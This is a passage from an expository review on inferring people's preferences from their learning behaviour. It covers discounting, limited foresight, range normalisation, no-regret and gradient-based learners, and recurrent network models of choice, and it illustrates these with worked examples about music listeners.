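The second explanation is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward delayed by d is worth only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. With k = 1 and d in days, $100 now is worth more than $110 tomorrow, which is valued at $55. But $110 in 31 days is worth more than $100 in 30 days ($3.44 against $3.23). Someone with such preferences can set out for the café and give in to donuts when she passes them. If she foresees this, she may take another street. In three simulated walks, the person ended up at the donut shop twice and the café once, and the model still gave a probability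 of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A model that didn't allow for this kind of inconsistency inferred that she preferred donuts.

Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain such walks. The participants, who had already seen the walker choose the café on earlier days, gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. This shows that the model's inferences about others somewhat resemble people's, but not that the inferred preferences are correct, because the walkers were figures on a map and had no preferences.

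In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), Reddy, Dragan and Levine take a different approach to the trade-off. They infer what a person believes her actions do by watching her perform tasks whose goals the observer already knows. If she steers the wrong way when her goal is known, the likely cause is a mistaken belief rather than an unusual taste. The observer can then use the inferred beliefs to work out what she wants in other tasks. For the listener, the equivalent would be to ask her to find some jazz and see which mix she opens. They tested the method in simulation and with 12 people. It treats a person's beliefs as fixed, so it suits someone with a settled misconception better than someone who is correcting it as she goes.

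### Limited foresight and attention

A person who knows exactly how a task works may still not plan very far ahead. Suppose a path gives a reward of −1 at each of its first two steps and r at the third. Ignoring noise and discounting, a person who looks three steps ahead takes the path whenever r is above 2, but one who looks only two steps ahead sees a loss of 2 and refuses, however large r is. An observer that assumes unlimited foresight will infer from the refusal that she doesn't much want what is at the end. Heavy discounting differs from limited foresight because a large enough reward can always overcome it.

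In route prediction, limiting how far ahead a model looks seems to matter little or even to help. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites the Google Maps work of Barnes and colleagues, in which looking ten steps ahead predicted drivers' routes at least as well as looking ahead without limit.

Kim and colleagues let foresight vary from moment to moment. Their method infers one reward function, which several planners share. Each planner adds up the reward over a fixed number of steps and uses a learned estimate for everything beyond. A separate network then estimates, from the current situation, how likely the person is to be using each planner:

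P(a | s) = Σ P(h | s) × π_h(a | s)

where h is the number of steps and π_h is the policy of the planner that looks h steps ahead. The data came from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. On episodes that the researchers had held back, the method's most probable action matched the person's actual one 65% of the time for the crossing and 72% for the highway, compared with 55% and 63% for a standard method.

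The inferred reward function was consistent with the one from the standard method, so most of the improvement in prediction seems to come from describing how people plan rather than from learning more about what they want. The method also fits one set of planners to the whole record, so it can't represent a person whose foresight improves with practice. This could matter a good deal for novices, who look two steps ahead but don't yet have a stored value, learned from experience, for the far end of the path.

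People can also leave options out of their plans. Suppose a listener with β = 2 values jazz at 1 and folk at 0, but notices the jazz button on only half of her visits. She then plays jazz 44% of the time, and an observer that assumes she always sees both buttons will infer that she slightly prefers folk.

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who plans as if only some of the objects on the road existed. Each possible set of objects C gets a score, which is the reward she would in fact earn by planning with that set, minus 1 for each object in it, plus a bias towards or against certain kinds of object. She picks a set at the start with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. The observer sees only her driving, so it has to add up the possibilities:

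P(actions | bias) = Σ P(actions | C) × P(C | bias)

In one scenario, a driver with a moderate bias to ignore ice crosses the first icy patch but avoids the second, which lies near parked cars. A driver with a strong bias crosses both.

Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers and tried to infer each one's biases from 125 trips. They inferred a bias to ignore traffic cones more accurately than a bias to ignore parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that even a driver with that bias usually takes the cars into account, so her behaviour provides little evidence of it. Each driver's biases stay fixed, the set of objects doesn't change during a trip, and the observer knows the reward function. Inferring the reward function as well would be harder, because a driver who doesn't notice ice and one who doesn't mind slipping may take the same route.

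## What counts as reward to the learner

The models so far give each outcome a fixed value, which the learner learns from. If an apple is worth 1 to her, it counts as 1 whether the alternative was nothing or something ten times better. But people seem to learn partly from how an outcome compares with the alternatives, so an observer may correctly infer what drove a person's learning and still be wrong about what she wants.

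### Ten points and one point

In *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* (2023), Molinaro and Collins reanalyse an experiment that Bavard and colleagues ran with 800 people in 2021. In the learning phase, participants saw four pairs of abstract symbols over 120 trials and tried to find the better symbol in each pair. The better symbol won points 75% of the time and the other 25%. A win was worth ten points in two pairs and one point in the other two. Participants chose the better symbol 71% of the time in the ten-point pairs and 67% in the one-point pairs.

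These two figures are surprisingly close, given that the symbols differed by 5 points on average in a ten-point pair and by only 0.5 in a one-point pair. If a softmax learner with settled values picks the better symbol 71% of the time when the difference is 5, it would pick it only about 52% of the time with the same β when the difference is 0.5.

The experimenters then mixed the pairs in a transfer test of another 120 trials. In one new pairing, participants chose between the worse ten-point symbol, worth 2.5 points on average, and the better one-point symbol, worth 0.75. They chose the ten-point symbol 42% of the time, significantly less than half.

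By itself, this could mean that ten points are worth less than three times as much to people as one point. Another dataset in the same paper is harder to explain that way. It covers 75 people, 47 of whom had schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder. Some pairs of symbols offered a win or nothing, and others offered nothing or a loss. In the most extreme case, participants chose between the better symbol of a losing pair, which gave nothing 90% of the time and a loss 10% of the time, and the worse symbol of a winning pair, which gave a win 10% of the time and otherwise nothing. Anyone who prefers winning to nothing and nothing to losing should choose the symbol from the winning pair. In pairings of this kind, participants chose it only 40% of the time.

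*Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD* (Anlló, Bavard and colleagues, 2023) argues that such effects also occur outside the Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations that psychologists usually study.

### Range normalisation

One explanation is that people rescale each reward by the range of outcomes in its context, meaning the set of options that they usually meet together:

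r′ = (r − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

The learner then applies the delta rule to r′ instead of r. A win becomes (10 − 0)/(10 − 0) = 1 in the ten-point pairs and (1 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 1 in the one-point pairs. After enough trials, the learner values the better symbol of every pair at about 0.75 and the worse one at about 0.25. With β = 2, she picks the worse ten-point symbol over the better one-point symbol only 27% of the time. When choosing between the better symbols of a ten-point pair and a one-point pair, she picks each half the time. An observer that assumes she learns from fixed rewards will infer that ten points and one point are worth the same to her.

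Even an observer who knows that she rescales her rewards can't infer from her choices how outcomes from different contexts rank if she fully normalises. Multiplying every reward in a context by a positive number and then adding a constant doesn't change the formula's result. The scale and zero point are therefore unknown separately for each context, whereas for an ordinary delta-rule learner the scale is a single unknown number for the whole record.

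LNC2, the Paris laboratory that ran the 2021 experiment, suggests that people take this shortcut because sorting outcomes into wins and losses helps them decide better and faster. They don't know what task will come next, so the immediate gain can outweigh a later mistake.

### Other ways to rescale a reward

Many neuroscientists have favoured divisive normalisation, in which the learner divides each reward by the sum of all the rewards on offer. Bavard and Palminteri (2023) tested it against range normalisation in *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* by varying the number of options in each context. The table shows the value a learner would assign to some of the study's options under each rule, based on average payoffs.

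| Option | Other options in its context | Divisive | Range | Range, cubed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86 points | 14 | 0.86 | 1 | 1 |
| 86 points | 14 and 50 | 0.57 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 points | 14 | 0.78 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 points | 14 and 86 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

Divisive normalisation predicts that a third option makes the best one look worse. In the first experiment, the 50 participants instead chose the 86-point option slightly more often in the transfer test if they had learned about it in a set of three. Range normalisation predicted transfer choices much better, but it overestimated how often people would choose the middle option, which they chose almost as rarely as the worst. Bavard and Palminteri therefore raised the normalised reward to a power, which averaged about 3 across participants. People still chose the best option more often if it paid 86 points than if it paid 50, so they had kept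 some information about the original amounts.

Molinaro and Collins propose that people also reward themselves for reaching a goal, which in these tasks is to get the best outcome available:

r′ = ω × g + (1 − ω) × r

Here g is 1 if the outcome is the best available and 0 otherwise, and ω is the weight on reaching the goal. Suppose we rescale the points so that ten points count as 1 and one point as 0.1. With ω = 0.5, a ten-point win gives a reward of 1 and a one-point win gives 0.55. The worse ten-point symbol is worth 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, and the better one-point symbol is worth 0.75 × 0.55 = 0.41. With β = 2, the learner picks the ten-point symbol 42% of the time, as participants did. Other values of ω and β would also give this figure.

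To separate this model from range normalisation, Molinaro and Collins gave 50 people two sets of three symbols. In each set, the symbols were worth an average of 14, 50 and 86 points. Participants sometimes saw a whole set and sometimes only two of its symbols. In one set, the middle symbol often appeared with only the worst one, so it was sometimes the best available. In the other set, it often appeared with only the best one. Range normalisation over the whole set gives the two middle symbols the same value. But when participants compared the two directly, they chose the one that had sometimes been the best available 76% of the time. They also rated it 56 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 39 for the other.

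Repetition could also explain this result, because participants had more reason to choose the preferred symbol during learning. Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025) argue in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making* that people mostly learn the actual rewards and then tend to repeat what they have often chosen, as in the choice kernel described earlier.

In one experiment, 49 people learned about two pairs of symbols. The symbols in the first pair gave a reward 70% and 50% of the time, and those in the second gave one 70% and 40% of the time. If people learn how much better a symbol is than its partner, they should later prefer the 70% symbol from the second pair. But participants had seen the first pair 50 times and the second 30 times, so they had chosen the first pair's 70% symbol more often. In the first transfer choice, 71% preferred that symbol. In similar tasks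 that showed both pairs equally often, 73% of 94 people preferred the 70% symbol with the weaker partner, or its equivalent.

The repetition model fitted best in 11 of 13 comparisons, including on the data that Bavard and Palminteri had used to support range normalisation. However, options that people had chosen more often received higher ratings than equally good alternatives. The model doesn't explain this, because in it repetition affects choices but not learned values.

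What an observer can infer depends on whether the learner has a repetition bias or rescales her rewards. A learner with a repetition bias still learns from the original rewards, so an observer that accounts for the repetition can infer their worth. Rescaling loses some of that information. Neither account explains everything, so an observer should allow for both a choice kernel, which captures the repetition bias, and partial rescaling.

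### Rewards that depend on a goal

An outcome can also be rewarding simply because the person was looking for it, as the goal pictures were in Molinaro and Collins's 2026 experiments. Participants learned less well when they had more goals. Trouble recognising the goals doesn't explain this, since participants identified them about as reliably with four goal pictures as with one.

Molinaro and Collins suggest that the load on working memory eases if the goals stay consistent, because people can then reduce them to a simple rule, such as "purple pictures count", and store it in long-term memory. They call this reward function compression.

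Part of the evidence comes from how quickly people pressed a key to collect a goal picture. In the experiment where a single feature identified the goals in some blocks, the average time fell from 422 to 316 milliseconds when the pictures were reused, and it fell more in the single-feature blocks. People who collected goals faster in one condition than in another also tended to learn better in that condition. But Molinaro and Collins acknowledge that faster responses may result from better learning instead of causing it. They also haven't modelled how people form the compressed rule.

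In another of their experiments, the goal pictures stayed the same across blocks. Participants eventually learned from them about as efficiently as from points, and came to prefer these initially neutral pictures to the others. So people can gradually come to like a goal that someone else sets for them.

An observer may therefore need to include the learner's current goal as an input to the reward function. Suppose a listener spends a week looking for jazz for a friend's party. Each suitable record is a success, so she learns where to find more. An observer whose model leaves out the goal will infer that she likes jazz. If the observer knows about the party, it can explain the same choices without changing its estimate of her taste.

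Compression could cause a different error. Suppose a shopper wants healthy food but has reduced this goal to looking for a green label. If a sugary cereal has one, finding it counts as a success, and she learns to buy it again. An observer that correctly infers the signal she learns from will conclude that she wants green labels. Molinaro and Collins connect their results to what philosophers call value capture, in which people come to pursue a simple measure instead of the richer values it stands for. They have not tested whether compression leads to such mistakes.

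### Choice and information as rewards

People will also give up some reward to make their own choices. As described earlier, Munuera and colleagues found that people usually prefer choosing an image to having the computer choose for them. In a second experiment with 36 people, the best image they could choose had a 75% chance of reward. They chose for themselves on 68% of trials when the computer's image also had a 75% chance, 49% when it had an 85% chance, and 39% when it had a 95% chance. Munuera and colleagues estimate that the two options were equally attractive when the computer's image had an 88% chance, so choosing was worth about 13 percentage points of reward probability. Similarly, a listener may pick her own records even though she would enjoy the service's automatic queue slightly more. An observer that ignores the value of choosing will underestimate how much she likes the music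 in the queue.

The exploration bonus represents the usefulness of information for later choices, but information may also be rewarding in itself. Munuera and colleagues considered curiosity as an explanation for the preference for choosing that they found. But curiosity should fade once there is nothing left to discover, and the preference did not decline during the test. An observer can use the same reasoning to distinguish curiosity about a genre from a liking for it, since only the liking should last once the genre is familiar.

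### What should the observer infer?

The observer could try to infer either the signal that drove the person's learning or what she would prefer if she compared the options directly and knew the facts. The two can conflict. In the 2021 experiment, the learning signal favoured a symbol worth 0.75 points on average over one worth 2.5.

An observer needs a person's learning signal to replay the record correctly and to predict what she will do next, because her choices depend on it. The signal may also reflect how much she enjoys an outcome. Molinaro and Collins give the example of someone who orders chocolate ice cream and then notices that the cart also sells pistachio, which she likes more. The chocolate hasn't changed, but she is now less satisfied with it. If comparisons affect enjoyment in this way, an observer shouldn't automatically treat them as mistakes.

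A person may also have no single considered preference to find. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* discusses an experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various amounts of money, while others received the mug first and then decided whether to sell it back. When people's choices differ between such situations, it isn't obvious which choice, if any, is correct.

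The case for considered preferences is strongest when the observer will act on what it infers. Range normalisation depends on which options appear together, so two listeners with the same taste could get different recommendations just because a service grouped its records differently for them. Following the normalised signal could leave a listener with records she enjoys less, as could also happen to a listener who overrates jazz because she learns more from good news.

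Checking whether a person knows what she is giving up can help an observer distinguish a reward from a learning error. When Molinaro and Collins's participants rated two equally good symbols at 56 and 39, at least one rating was wrong about the payoffs. Munuera and colleagues' participants estimated payoffs fairly accurately, with no significant difference in accuracy between images they chose and images the computer chose. They seem to have known roughly how much they gave up by choosing for themselves, and they still wanted to choose. An observer therefore has good reason to include the value of choosing in the reward function, and to treat the difference between the two symbols' ratings as an error in learning.

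The observer could distinguish these cases by telling the person the payoffs and asking her to choose again. If she switches to the ten-point symbol, the context had misled her, but if she keeps choosing the one-point symbol, she may really prefer the more reliable win. Asking her to rate the options without telling her the payoffs is not enough, because her ratings may have the same bias as her choices. Bavard and Palminteri reproduced the pattern of transfer choices almost exactly from participants' ratings.

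The observer should describe both options in the same way. According to a summary by the French research funder ANR, a 2023 study by Garcia and colleagues found that people gave too little weight to what they had learned from experience when the alternative was described in symbols. Repeating the comparison may also help. *Implicit Counterfactual Effect in Partial Feedback Reinforcement Learning* reports that about 65% of participants initially preferred one of two equally valuable options because of the alternatives they had learned it with. Over four comparisons, the preference pointed in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant.

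A music service can play a listener records from two different playlists, one after the other, and ask which she prefers, even though it can't state what a record is worth to her. If she chooses the same record on several days and over different alternatives, those choices are better evidence of her taste than her choices within either playlist.

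## Assuming less about the learner

An observer can get any part of a learner model wrong, from the learning rate to the way a person rescales her rewards. In the simulations of Chan and colleagues, an assistant with the wrong model often left the player worse off than no assistant. Other researchers therefore assume only that the learner improves, and ask how much her improvement reveals about the reward function. Some of them specify the exact direction of every improvement, while others require only that the reward she misses per choice eventually falls to zero. Both groups tested their methods on simulated learners or not at all, so any evidence that people learn in these ways has to come from other work.

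### Learners who follow the gradient

Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, make one of the strongest assumptions. Their learner changes her policy in the direction that increases her expected return fastest. They also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of visible features φ, such as which region of a grid a square belongs to:

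R(s, a) = ω₁φ₁(s, a) + ω₂φ₂(s, a) + …

The observer knows the features and wants the weights ω. Let θ be the parameters of the learner's policy, and let ψ(θ) be the discounted total of each feature that she can expect to collect with that policy. One step of learning is then

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + αₜ ∇ψ(θₜ) ω

where ∇ψ(θₜ) contains the amount by which each total would change if she adjusted each parameter slightly. It doesn't depend on what she likes, so the observer can estimate it from her behaviour. If the observer also knows θ and α, only ω is missing. It chooses the ω that makes the two sides agree as closely as possible over all the steps, which is ordinary linear regression.

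For a listener choosing between two genres, the equation reduces to a single line. If π is her current probability of playing jazz, a gradient step changes the log odds of jazz by

2απ(1 − π)[r(jazz) − r(folk)]

Suppose α = 0.4 and her probability of choosing jazz rises from 0.50 to 0.55 in one step. The log odds have risen by 0.20, so jazz is worth 1 more to her than folk. If α were 0.8, the same change would mean jazz is worth only 0.5 more. When the learning rates are unknown, Ramponi and colleagues alternate between estimating α and estimating ω until both settle. As with any policy-gradient learner, this gives the relative sizes of the weights but not their scale.

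The policy is hard to measure. The observer would need about 800 plays before the step and 800 after it to tell a probability of 0.50 from one of 0.55 with reasonable confidence. Simulated learners can supply this much data. On a grid with five regions, worth −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0, the method recovered the weights from four kinds of learner, including a Q-learner that doesn't take gradient steps. In two simulated robot tasks, 16 copies of the learner ran in parallel, and the observer used only the last 10 of 20 learning steps because the earlier ones were too noisy. It inferred useful rewards in both tasks. But a stationary observer misreads a human novice most during the early steps, so a method that has to skip them is much less appealing.

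Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, allow any reward function, with no need for a list of features. Their learner uses REINFORCE with a small learning rate that the observer knows:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + αγᵗ R(sₜ₊₁) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The observer sees only states and actions, so it must first reconstruct the policies. It groups 15 consecutive trajectories into a bundle and fits one policy to each bundle. It then trains a neural network to assign the rewards that best explain the changes from one bundle to the next. On a 7×7 grid, a new agent that learned from the inferred rewards earned 57.8 on average, compared with 57.5 for one that learned from the true rewards. The shape of the reward function began to appear with only the first 750 of 5,000 episodes. The estimates varied most for squares that the learner rarely visited.

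A larger bundle of trajectories gives a better estimate of the policy but also mixes policies that differ more. Bundling works only if the learner changes slowly, but people can learn a lot from a single reward, as they did in the maze of Lehmann and colleagues. A person who crossed a 7×7 grid 15 times would probably know the way by the end, so a single bundle would combine her first guesses with her final route. If people do follow the gradient, they seem to take large steps.

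### Learners who improve their policy

Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, start from the idea that the learner replaces her policy with a better one. To make this precise, they assume "soft policy improvement". The learner works out the action values of her current policy π₁ and then adopts the softmax policy for those values:

π₂(a | s) ∝ exp[β Q₁(s, a)]

Q₁ includes a small bonus for keeping her choices varied. Apart from an unknown constant for each state, the observer can read Q₁ off the new policy as log π₂(a | s)/β. The reward for an action is its value minus the discounted value of what follows, so the observer can subtract one from the other. The result is

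r(s, a) = (1/β){log π₂(a | s) + γ E[D(s′)]}

where D(s′) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between π₁ and π₂ in the next state, a measure of how much she has changed her behaviour there. Two successive policies are therefore enough to infer a reward function. The unknown constants mean that it may differ from the true one by reward shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

Suppose a gallery's left corridor leads to a room with coffee and water, and the right corridor to a room with two kinds of juice. Coffee is worth 1 to a visitor and everything else 0. She starts by choosing at random, with β = 2 and no discounting. After one improvement she turns left 73% of the time and, in the left room, takes coffee 88% of the time. The formula gives these rewards:

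| Choice | Inferred reward |
|---|---|
| Turn left | 0.06 |
| Turn right | −0.66 |
| Coffee | −0.06 |
| Water | −1.06 |
| Either juice | −0.35 |

The individual numbers are misleading, because she doesn't care which corridor she walks down, but the differences between whole routes are correct. Turning left and taking coffee adds up to 0 and every other route adds up to −1, so the coffee route is 1 better than the rest, as it is for her.

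In a grid test, Jacq and colleagues gave the observer two exact policies, one random and one improved. The learner's improved policy scored 0.72, while the observer's inferred reward led to the best possible score of 5.68. They then gave the observer only 1,000 actions from each policy and a wrong value of β, and tried other kinds of learner:

| Learner | Improvements observed | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
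|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random improvements | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The observer did better than three of the four learners, and its lower score for Q-learning is within the variation between runs. But the method failed to recover the reward weights when Ramponi and colleagues tried it on a policy-gradient learner.

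Soft policy improvement assumes not only that the learner gets better, but also that she knows the value of every action under her current policy, including actions she has never tried. In a bandit, where choices don't affect later situations, a single improvement would make her the Boltzmann-rational expert of the standard method. The assumption therefore suits someone who knows what she likes and is still working out how to get it, but not a listener who has never heard jazz. The observer also loses one advantage of watching a learner, which is being able to tell shaped reward functions apart. Giles and Chan's observer could do this by watching a Q-learner, but shaping doesn't change how this learner improves.

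People also make mistakes as they learn, so they don't improve at every step either. A listener who dislikes her first jazz record will move away from jazz even if it is the better genre for her. Ramponi and colleagues raise this objection to Jacq's method, but their own gradient learner has a similar problem. That learner follows the average reward of each option, so one unlucky record would never mislead it.

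### Learners with low regret

A much weaker assumption is that the learner's average regret per choice falls towards zero as she makes more choices. Researchers call such a learner a no-regret learner. She may explore in any way and make any number of early mistakes, as long as her mistakes become rare enough.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer can always learn to pick good actions from such a person by predicting that her last action was the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total regret is at most 1 more than hers. With several states, the observer remembers her last action in each state, and the difference is at most the number of states. For a music service, this means recommending whatever the listener has just played. The service will do about as well as she does, but it can't help her find music she hasn't played.

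They also prove that the observer can't in general infer more than the best action. Suppose a listener plays jazz every evening, and consider two reward functions:

- Jazz and folk are both worth 0.5.
- Jazz is worth 1 and folk is worth 0.

The learner has no regret under either reward function, and she behaves the same way under both. Whatever the observer estimates, it will be wrong about one of the functions by at least half the distance between them, however long it watches. Requiring the rewards to add up to a fixed total doesn't help, because they add up to 1 in both functions.

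This listener never explores, so she is the worst case. Guo and colleagues measure how much exploration helps. If n is the number of times that a learner can be expected to try an inferior option, the observer's average error in estimating its worth is at least

(1/16) × min(1/√n, 1)

for at least one of two similar sets of payoffs. This holds for any learning algorithm and any method of inference. An observer who saw every reward would still have only n samples of that option, and watching the choices alone can't provide more. The bound is generous, since after four tries it rules out only average errors below about 0.03. The rate matters more, because halving the error takes four times as many tries.

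Good learners therefore reveal little about bad options. With the most efficient algorithms, the number of times a learner tries an inferior option grows only with the logarithm of her total number of choices. If blues were the inferior option for such a listener, she would play only four times as many blues records in her first hundred million records as in her first hundred. For two options, Guo and colleagues show that the observer's squared error is roughly proportional to the gap in worth divided by the learner's regret, which is the reward she gives up while exploring. The more she gives up, the more precisely the observer can infer what the worse option is worth to her.

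They also give methods that come close to this limit, but only for an observer that knows the learner's algorithm. One such algorithm is successive elimination, in which the learner plays all the remaining options in turn and drops one when its average falls too far behind the best. After m rounds, the margin for dropping an option is

2√(2 log T / m)

where T is the total number of choices she will make. When she drops an option, the gap between the averages has just reached the margin, so the margin is a good estimate of the gap. Suppose a listener with rewards between 0 and 1 will play 10,000 records. If she drops blues after 100 rounds, it is worth about 0.86 less to her than her favourite genre. If she drops it after 400, the gap is about 0.43.

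When a learner adds an uncertainty bonus to each option's average, the observer looks for the last time she returned from an inferior option to her favourite. The two options' totals were nearly equal at that point, so the observer can infer the difference in averages from the difference in bonuses. An observer that doesn't know the size of the margins or bonuses can still infer relative gaps, for example that blues is twice as far below jazz as folk is. An estimate based only on how often she tries each option doesn't converge to the true gap.

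People stop trying worse options sooner than these algorithms do. Few listeners would play a hundred blues records before giving up on a genre they like so much less. People also choose partly at random, whereas both algorithms always make the same choice after the same rewards. Guo and colleagues leave randomised learners as an open problem.

Many people probably don't meet the no-regret condition. A softmax listener with β = 2 who values jazz at 1 and folk at 0 will play folk 12% of the time however long she listens, losing an average of 0.12 per record. A listener who learns more from good news than from bad may permanently prefer the worse genre. An observer that assumes she meets the condition will then mistake that genre for her favourite, and more data won't correct the error.

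### Learners whose beliefs converge

Abdel Sadek and colleagues get stronger results for a learner who chooses by softmax with a fixed β and whose estimates approach the true rewards. The results are stronger because she never stops choosing inferior options, and how often she chooses them shows how inferior they are. Her continuing mistakes also mean that she can't be a no-regret learner unless all options are equally good.

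The observer's method is simple. If p(a) is the share of her choices so far that went to action a, the estimate is

R(a) = (1/β)[log p(a) − average of log p over all actions] + constant

This is the stationary observer's calculation, which ignores the order of the choices. It works in the long run because her early choices become a shrinking share of the record. If the total error in her own estimates grows no faster than √T, the observer's total error grows at about the same rate, apart from a logarithmic factor, so its average error per choice tends to zero.

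The guarantee is weak for short records. The error bound is inversely proportional to the smallest choice probability, so a single unpopular option can weaken it. For the listener with β = 2, who plays folk 12% of the time, the part of the bound that covers random variation in her choices is still about 1.3 after 1,000 records (with 95% confidence), which is more than the whole difference between the genres. The typical error from this source would be only about 0.02, so the method may do much better than the bound guarantees. But given three folk plays followed by three jazz plays, it would still infer that she likes the two genres equally.

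People's estimates may not converge. If the rewards vary, a delta-rule learner's estimates keep fluctuating, and if her learning rates are unequal, they fluctuate around the wrong value. Another problem, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge, is that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would need perfect estimates of the action values. The model therefore doesn't capture the limits on human reasoning.

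They leave two conjectures open. Both concern how far the choice probabilities that follow from the observer's estimate are from those that follow from the true reward function, measured by the KL divergence and added up over T choices:

- With a single state and |A| actions, some method keeps this total within a constant multiple of β√(|A|T).
- With several states, some method keeps it within β√T times a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions.

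If these are true, they would also limit the reward that an observer loses by acting on its estimates. Abdel Sadek and colleagues don't know whether their existing bounds are the best possible, or how much an observer would gain by acting on the learner's behalf, as Chan's assistant does. They also ask whether the results extend to random rewards, as when a listener likes some jazz records and dislikes others. So far, the theory assumes that the listener finds every jazz record equally good.

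### Inferring beliefs instead of rewards

Petriconi and colleagues don't try to infer the true rewards. They look for the learner's beliefs at each moment, which may be wrong and may still be changing. In the family of learners they study, the probability of choosing an option is

P(a) = v([Q(a) − k]/σ(a))

Here Q(a) is her estimate, σ(a) is her uncertainty about it, v is an increasing curve such as the normal distribution function Φ, and k is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. As explained earlier, the observer can compute σ without seeing any rewards. To find how much better she thinks her most-played option m is than another option a, it inverts the formula:

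Q(m) − Q(a) = σ(m)v⁻¹(P(m)) − σ(a)v⁻¹(P(a))

Suppose a listener plays folk 70% of the time and jazz 30%, and her uncertainty is 0.1 for folk and 0.3 for jazz. With v = Φ, the formula implies that she currently values folk at 0.21 more than jazz. Most of this gap comes from her uncertainty about jazz, as she would play jazz even less if she were sure of her estimate of its value. The gap also depends on the choice of formula, since an exact Thompson sampler with the same uncertainties and choice probabilities would have a gap of only 0.17.

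The inversion fails once she has settled on folk, because very different beliefs then produce nearly the same behaviour. If she plays jazz 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that she won't play it at all in the next 100 records. An observer that estimated the probability from those records would get 0 and infer an infinite gap. If she stopped playing jazz altogether, even watching her for much longer wouldn't help, because her choices would no longer depend on whether she thinks jazz is slightly worse than folk or terrible.

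The observer therefore has to measure her choice probabilities while she is still exploring, which is when they change fastest. Petriconi and colleagues avoid this in some simulations by having the learner update her beliefs only after each batch of 500 to 2,000 choices. With four options and 20 batches of 1,000 choices, their bound guarantees with 95% confidence that every estimated probability is within about 0.06 of the true one. But a person may change her mind after one record. Their overall measure of error also counts the error as zero in rounds that are unsuitable for inversion. In the simulations, this measure fell over time, while the average error in the suitable rounds levelled off.

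Beliefs are useful for predicting what a person will do next. Inferring what she would like if she knew more also requires an update rule, which brings back the cognitive model that the observer was trying to avoid. Suppose her estimates for folk and jazz are equal, and after she plays one jazz record, her estimate for folk is 0.15 higher than her estimate for jazz. She didn't play folk, so if she forgets nothing, her estimate for folk is unchanged and her estimate for jazz must have fallen by 0.15. With a learning rate of 0.3, the record was worth 0.5 less than she expected. An error of 0.05 in measuring the change would shift this result by 0.17, or by 0.5 if the learning rate were 0.1.

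### What the observer gives up

The four presses on the fruit machine gave odds of 15 to 1 that the learner liked apples. The methods in this section would get almost no evidence about her preferences from those presses. Most of these methods need a good estimate of the learner's policy at several stages, or a record long enough that her early choices don't matter. They also don't use the fact that she left button A immediately after it gave her a banana. A cognitive model can get evidence from a single choice because it predicts how she will respond to each outcome.

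In exchange, an observer that assumes less has fewer details to get wrong. The no-regret result holds whether a person learns by the delta rule, remembers her last few outcomes or plans ahead, provided she stops making serious mistakes. This robustness is most useful when the observer has a long record and only needs to know which option is best. The gradient and policy-improvement methods suit tasks in which each attempt involves many decisions and progress is slow. Ramponi and colleagues give the example of a driver learning a new circuit, whose early laps also show which situations she is trying to avoid.

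A cognitive model works better for a listener's first few weeks on a music service, because she makes few choices and changes quickly. The observer can still use the weaker assumptions later as a check. If the observer infers from the model that she likes folk best but she has settled on jazz, either the model is wrong or something other than her taste, such as habit or an early run of bad folk records, is keeping her on jazz. Playing her more folk would help show which.

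## Learner models trained on behavioural data

An observer can also estimate the learning rule from data, instead of choosing in advance between a delta rule, a Kalman filter and a habit model. Researchers have recorded millions of choices in experiments where they knew what each participant earned, and a flexible model trained on these records can estimate how people respond to rewards. The observer would then use that model in place of the hand-written learner when it replays a record. Such models usually predict choices better than hand-written ones do, but they can still be useless for inferring rewards.

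### Small recurrent networks

A recurrent neural network keeps a set of numbers, called units, and updates them after every event. A delta-rule learner does the same with its action values, but it uses a fixed update formula. The network's formula depends on weights, which training adjusts until the network's predictions match the recorded choices.

Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, used networks with very few units. Each network takes the previous action, state and reward and returns a probability for every action. A network with one or two units has 40 to 80 weights, while the hand-written models have 2 to 10 parameters. The human data came from a three-option task in which the payoffs changed (1,010 people), a four-option bandit with drifting payoffs from 0 to 100 (918 people) and the two-step task (1,961 people).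 In all three, networks with two to four units predicted choices better than any hand-written model that tracks the same number of quantities, and networks with 5 to 20 units did best. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar describe some of the improvements as numerically modest.

These networks need a lot of data. When Ji-An and colleagues trained one on a single animal, it needed 500 to 3,000 trials to outperform the hand-written models, but their human participants had made only 150 to 200 choices each. They therefore trained a large network on data from all subjects, then a small one for each subject to reproduce the large network's probabilities. For one mouse, this cut the number of trials needed from 3,000 to 350. An observer can't train a network on the person it is observing, because it doesn't know what rewards she received. It has to train on other people's data and assume that she learns as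 they do.

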